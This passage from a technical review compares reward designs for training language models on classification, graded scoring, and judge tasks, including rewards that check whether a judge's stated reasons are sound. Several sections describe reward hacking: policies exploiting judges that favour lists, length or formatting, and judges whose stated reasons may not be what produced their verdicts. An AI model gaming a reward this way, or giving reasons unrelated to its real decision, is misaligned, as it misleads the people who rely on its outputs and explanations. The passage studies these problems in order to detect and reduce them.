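A weak baseline makes the average gain look larger than it should. The fine-tuned model scored 73.8% on SST-2, below the 75.7% that the same model got from a prompt with no training at all, and far below the 93.5% of BERT-base, a much smaller model. Something evidently went wrong in that fine-tuning run. SST-2 alone supplies 40% of the total gain over the nine tasks in the average, and without it the average gain falls from 6.3 points to 4.3. Liao and colleagues got 96.2% on SST-2 by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B in the ordinary way, about the same as the 96.4% that Somayajula and colleagues reached with PPO. (The test sets differ, so the comparison is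 rough.)

Rewarding the label doesn't always beat fine-tuning. In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, Jungo and Fischer (2025) trained Llama 3.2 11B on 1,600 scanned documents of 16 types, such as letters and invoices. On test documents from the same collection, the policy trained with reinforcement learning got 77.5% right and the fine-tuned model got 85.6%. On more modern documents from other sources, the policy got 96.2% right and the fine-tuned model 94.2%, a difference of about 20 documents out of 1,002. Jungo and Fischer had trouble keeping the training stable, which may explain some of the policy's lower accuracy on documents from the original collection.

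Classification also gives some algorithms little to learn from. GRPO, which Jungo and Fischer used, learns from a question only if its sampled answers earn different rewards. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) notes that with only a few possible labels, the sampled answers are often all the same. If a policy gives the right label to a question 96% of the time, eight sampled answers will all be right 72% of the time. The paper's variant of GRPO keeps only groups of answers with differing rewards, and it reached its best result three to five times faster than a version without this filter.

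A developer can also use rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The policy answers each question several times, a program keeps the answers with the gold label, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a method of this kind came close to GRPO, provided that the samples came from the current policy. It also explains that the two methods are hard to compare because GRPO in effect ignores questions that the policy always or never gets right, so the two methods learn from different data even when they start with the same questions.

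### When the answer is a number

An exact-match reward on a graded task gives a near miss the same reward as a wild guess. A reward that shrinks with distance from the correct score distinguishes the two, but it helps only if the policy's sampled answers differ. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that reads chatbot answers, reasons about them and scores each one. Fine-tuning had already taught it to predict scores well. The table shows the correlation between the model's scores and the reference scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four benchmarks.

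| Reward | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 63.2 |
| 1 for the exact score, 0 otherwise | 64.1 |
| Minus the squared error of the written score | 63.4 |
| REAL, based on the expected score | 67.9 |

The expected score is the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one. Suppose the gold score is 5 and the model writes two chains of reasoning, both ending in 5. After the first chain, it gives 5 a probability of 90% and 4 a probability of 10%, so the expected score is 4.9 and the squared error 0.01. After the second, the probabilities are 70% and 30%, so the expected score is 4.7 and the squared error 0.09. A reward based only on the written score would be the same for both chains. REAL's reward is higher for the first, so the model learns which reasoning leads more firmly to the right score. REAL also adjusts the score probabilities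 directly, as supervised training would, and rewards the probability of the gold score.

All of REAL's improvement came on the three benchmarks that differed from the training data. On the fourth, the correlation fell slightly, from 93.9 to 93.2.

Distance rewards worked better for Somayajula and colleagues on STS-B, probably because their fine-tuned model had more to learn. They also helped in *PoLi-RL* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-8B to rate how similar two sentences are in a stated respect. For example, a sentence about a basketball player shooting from beyond the three-point line and one about a player taking a free throw describe similar actions but different distances from the basket. Rank correlation with the gold ratings, multiplied by 100, was 40.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.2 with a distance reward. A reward for putting a whole batch of sentence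 pairs in the right order gave 38.2, barely more than the untrained model's 37.9. The best result, 48.2, came from starting with a distance reward and adding rewards for correct order later.

The batch reward probably failed because all the answers in a batch shared it, so a good answer could get a low reward because other answers were wrong. In the later stage of the successful version, each answer got its own reward for how close it put its sentence pair to the correct place in the order. With 24 pairs, an answer that puts its pair fifth when the pair belongs eighth gets 1 − 3/23, or 0.87.

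All these rewards require a gold answer to every training question. Liao and colleagues instead studied a setting where labels are scarce, using at most 5,000 labelled examples per task and treating the remaining questions as unlabelled. A reward model trained on the labels can score answers to those remaining questions, which a program can't do without gold answers. They did not compare the two approaches on labelled questions, but a learned reward model adds little there, since at best it reproduces the gold labels.

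### Adding a reward for the explanation

Rewarding a policy only for its labels does not train it to explain them well. This matters if people act on the explanations, for example if a moderator reads a model's reasons for flagging a post. Liao and colleagues therefore also trained policies on a mixture of their two rewards, using the label-trained reward model to score the label and the ranking-trained one to score the rationale.

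The two scores had very different sizes. During training, the label score settled at around 5, while the rationale score stayed within 1. To keep the label score from dominating, Liao and colleagues capped it at a value $\lambda$:

$$r_{\text{mixed}} = \min(r_{\text{label}}, \lambda) + r_{\text{rationale}}$$

They don't give the value of the cap. Here is an invented example with a cap of 3.

| Answer | Label score | Rationale score | Plain sum | Capped sum |
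|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right label, thin explanation | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| B: right label, good explanation | 4.2 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| C: wrong label, good explanation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The plain sum puts A ahead of B, although both have the right label and B explains it better. With the cap, B comes first and C stays last. Early in training, when many label scores are below the cap, the policy mostly learns to get labels right. Once the label scores exceed the cap, only the rationale score can raise the total.

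The cap can fail because Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the level of the scores. On another question, the right label might score 7 and the wrong one 4. Both would exceed the cap of 3, so the explanation alone would determine which answer received more reward. A developer with gold labels can avoid this by replacing the label score with a fixed reward for the right label.

To judge the rationales, Liao and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers in random order, one from a trained policy and one from the fine-tuned model it started from. The table gives averages over the five base models. The last column shows the gain in label accuracy over the policy with the ranking-trained reward.

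| Reward | Policy's answer better | Equal | Policy's answer worse | Label gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking-trained | 39% | 36% | 26% | – |
| Label-trained | 31% | 38% | 32% | 0.69 points |
| Mixture | 38% | 37% | 26% | 0.60 points |

The ranking-trained reward improved the explanations, though it had hardly changed the labels. The label-trained reward improved only the labels. The mixture achieved nearly all of both gains. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 preferred answers from the policy trained on the mixture 34% of the time and those from the policy trained on the ranking-trained reward 33%.

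All the published shares are whole percentages that add up to 100, which suggests that GPT-4 judged 100 questions per comparison. If so, a 13-point lead for one base model has a standard error of about 8 points and could be due to chance. The average lead over all five models has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is probably real.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4 both ranked the training answers for the ranking-trained reward model and judged the final answers, using the same six criteria. The result therefore shows that the policies learned to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that tests with human judges are still needed.

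One published example illustrates the risk. The policy with the mixture and the one with the label-trained reward both scored the carrot sentences 1.000, when the correct score was 2.5. The mixture's explanation has bold headings and an extra point about the sentences' "semantic field". This longer explanation supports the same wrong score, although Liao and colleagues present it as an improvement.

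Other developers set the balance with a weight instead of a cap. *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) trains a model to grade essays and write feedback. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the reward depends on accurate grades and how much on feedback that resembles a teacher model's reasoning. Measuring resemblance takes little computation, but rewarding it limits the model to learning what the teacher already does.

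### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Liao's ranking-trained reward models learned a lot about explanations but too little about labels. Generative reward models, which write out reasons before a verdict, can have the reverse problem. Developers usually reward them only for the correct verdict, so training doesn't check the reasons.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *R-Align*. A user writes that a presentation went terribly. Answer A offers sympathy and some advice in a bulleted list, while answer B is a lecture about the amygdala. The judge correctly prefers A, but its stated reason is that the list is easy to scan. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. A policy trained with this judge could earn its reward by writing lists.

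Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how common it is on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared chatbot answers and wrote down their reasons. A language model extracted the main points from the person's critique and from the judge's, then calculated their overlap:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the judge's points that the person also made, and $R$ is the share of the person's points that the judge found. If the person made two points and the judge three, with one in common, $P$ is 1/3, $R$ is 1/2 and the overlap is 0.4. In their training reward, Wang and colleagues count a critique as sound if the overlap is above 0.5.

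When the models reached the correct verdict, their critiques were still flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for RM-R1, a dedicated judge with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, the same researchers found that correct answers hardly ever came with invalid reasoning. Lucky guesses are rarer there because a mathematics problem has many possible answers, while a comparison has only two possible verdicts.

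Guessing alone could produce rates of this size. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better answer in 82% of HelpSteer3 pairs. A judge that found the decisive difference in 64% of pairs and guessed on the other 36% would also be right 82% of the time, and 22% of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses. Real judges probably don't guess at random, though. They may rely on cues such as length or formatting, which a policy can learn to exploit.

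### Whether sound reasons predict better policies

Lai and colleagues define spurious correctness as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons miss the factor that decided the comparison. They also define a fidelity score, the share of all pairs where both the verdict and the reasons are right. This score equals verdict accuracy multiplied by the share of correct verdicts with sound reasons.

They compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, on three benchmarks.

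| Benchmark | RRM-32B: right verdicts | of which spurious | Qwen3-14B: right verdicts | of which spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 59.0% | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2, pairs | 88.5% | 36.7% | 87.9% | 20.1% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.1% | 62.4% | 65.2% | 36.9% |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B are almost identical in accuracy. Lai and colleagues used each as the judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

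Across all the judges used for training, verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the resulting policies' average test score, and the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.95. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.22 for verdict accuracy, and 0.92 and 0.96 for fidelity.

This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. The published correlations fit a set of seven judges, and Lai and colleagues give the figures needed to recalculate them for the other six. Recalculating without RRM-32B gives correlations of 0.81 for verdict accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity on HelpSteer3, 0.66 and 0.81 on RewardBench 2, and 0.65 and 0.92 on PPE. Fidelity is still the better predictor each time, but by much less. With only six judges, a correlation below about 0.81 could easily be chance. The six are also closely related, since all are versions of Qwen3. The most valuable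 result is therefore RRM-32B itself, because checking its reasons would have revealed a problem that its accuracy did not show.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use a finer measure. They break each person's written reasons into separate points, have the judge list its own reasons, and calculate the share of the person's points that the judge's reasons match. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one point, so a single vague reason can't count for several.

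In one example, a user wants advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the better answer. The human annotator gave four reasons for preferring it, including that the other answer omits the app's name and exceeds the limit. o3 found three of the four, while o3-mini found none and instead cited the better answer's use of emoji and its statement that the advertisements were under 100 characters. Over the whole test, the two models had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's share of matched reasons was almost 50% lower. Even the best models found only about 40% of the human reasons.

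The paper calls this gap "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. The paper's tests show shallow judging but no evidence of such goals.

### Training judges on their reasons

All three papers also train judges with a reward that depends on the reasons, but they differ in how they treat a correct verdict with poor reasons.

| Judge's output | Verdict-only reward | Lai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* |
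|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound reasons | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ | Up to 1 |
| Right verdict, unsound reasons | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1 for sound reasons.)

None of the rewards gives credit for good reasons when the verdict is wrong, unlike Liao's mixture, where a good rationale can partly make up for a wrong label. Wang and colleagues tried rewarding reasons regardless of the verdict, and accuracy fell. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tried rewarding reasons alone, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

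The last column of the table is the verdict score, 0 or 1, multiplied by the average precision of the judge's reasons. Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose a person gave four reasons and the judge lists five. If the judge's first and third reasons match the person's, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16.

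Verdict-only training made the reasons worse in both studies that tracked them. Lai and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. With their own reward, accuracy was 76.3% and spurious correctness was 29.2%. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, verdict-only training lowered the share of human reasons the model found from 25% to 21%, while the product reward raised it to 37%. The share of the model's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with the verdict-only reward and fell to almost zero with the product reward.

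The product reward's advantage was smaller on unfamiliar material. On creative writing, where a different group of annotators had supplied the reasons, it raised the share of reasons found only from 24% to 25%, while verdict-only training lowered that share to 17%.

The policies improved too. When the judge was trained with Lai's reward, the policy's average score over eight tests was 61.7 instead of 59.4 with the larger judge, and 59.7 instead of 57.6 with the smaller one. Most of the gain came from open-ended chat. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, every trained policy scored below the untrained model. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the policy's score on creative writing rose from 62.0% to 69.1%. Its score on hard prompts rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, which is within the margin of error.

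People's written reasons are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a critique would match a person's. They updated it throughout the judge's training, because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. The second model let them use 164,000 comparisons, most of which had no written reasons. A simpler method, which rewarded the reasons where human critiques existed and the verdict elsewhere, did worse than ignoring the reasons.

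Their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for a judge trained the same way but without a reward for its reasons. (The paper reports an average of 64.8%, which doesn't match its own benchmark scores.) Policies trained with the two judges differed more. On average across four language models used as evaluators, the policy trained with the new judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. Its lead ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as evaluator to about 5 with Qwen3 Max. Rewarding reasons made each training step 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one.

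### Who checks the checker

These measurements all depend on language models. For two of their three benchmarks, Lai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro which answer was better and had it write the reference reasons. For the third, HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of several annotators. Gemini 3 Pro also decided whether each judge's reasons agreed with the reference. When it was itself the judge being tested, its rate of spurious correctness was between 1.6% and 5.6%, the lowest in the study, which is unsurprising because it had helped produce the reference reasons and was checking its own agreement with them.

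Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's decisions with human ones on 53 cases and got an $F_1$ of 0.90. That is less impressive than it looks, because a checker that approved every critique would get 0.75 if 60% of them were sound, as Gemini's own figures for that judge suggest.

Wang and colleagues tested their checkers on 49 hand-labelled critiques. When they asked GPT-5 mini directly whether a critique was sound, it agreed with the human label 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 86% when it compared the critique's main points with a person's. The standard error on the higher figure is about 5 points, so having human reasons to compare with clearly helped.

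Rates of flawed reasoning from different studies aren't interchangeable. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, but Lai and colleagues found only 12%. The two studies used different references and different rules for what counted as a match. An evaluator can use such rates to compare judges within one study, but not as absolute error rates.

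A reference list can also be incomplete. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* shows that two different language models give almost the same scores when they match reasons, so the matching is consistent, but a valid reason that no annotator wrote down still gets no credit. Lai and colleagues consider this a minor problem because strong models mostly agree with their references, though those references also came from a strong model. A judge's written reasons also may not be what produced its verdict, since it could learn to list the reasons people like and still decide by response length.

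### Choosing a reward for a task

When every training question in a categorical task has a gold label, the developer should reward the policy directly for matching it. Careful fine-tuning and rejection sampling are worth trying first, since a badly tuned baseline can make reinforcement learning look better than it is. Questions that the policy answers correctly only some of the time are the most useful for training. If only some questions have labels, a reward model trained on those labels can score the answers to the rest.

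If people will read the explanations, the developer can give a reward of 1 for the right label and, only when the label is right, up to 0.5 more for a good explanation. That way, no explanation can make up for a wrong label. This requires a second model to score every explanation, and some human checking to find out whether higher scores reflect better explanations or only longer ones.

For a graded task, a reward based on distance from the gold score is a good starting point. When fine-tuning has already brought the policy close to the gold scores, a reward based on the expected score gives it more to learn from. If rank correlation is the final measure, the developer can introduce rewards for correct order later. Where annotators disagreed widely, as they did about the carrot, the developer could give the full reward for any score within about half a point of the gold one, so that the policy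 doesn't learn noise. A learned reward model for a graded task should train on near misses as well as large errors.

Where there is no gold label, as with advice or creative writing, the developer needs human comparisons, and it is worth asking annotators for their reasons too. Even a few hundred written reasons are enough to check a judge for spurious correctness before it is used to train a policy. Training the judge on its reasons requires many more written reasons, or a second model that predicts what people would have written. The models that write reference reasons, check the judge and evaluate the final policy should come from different developers, and people should verify a sample of the checker's decisions. If people agree with the checker 90% of the time, a sample of 53 cases gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 400 reduces it to 1.5.
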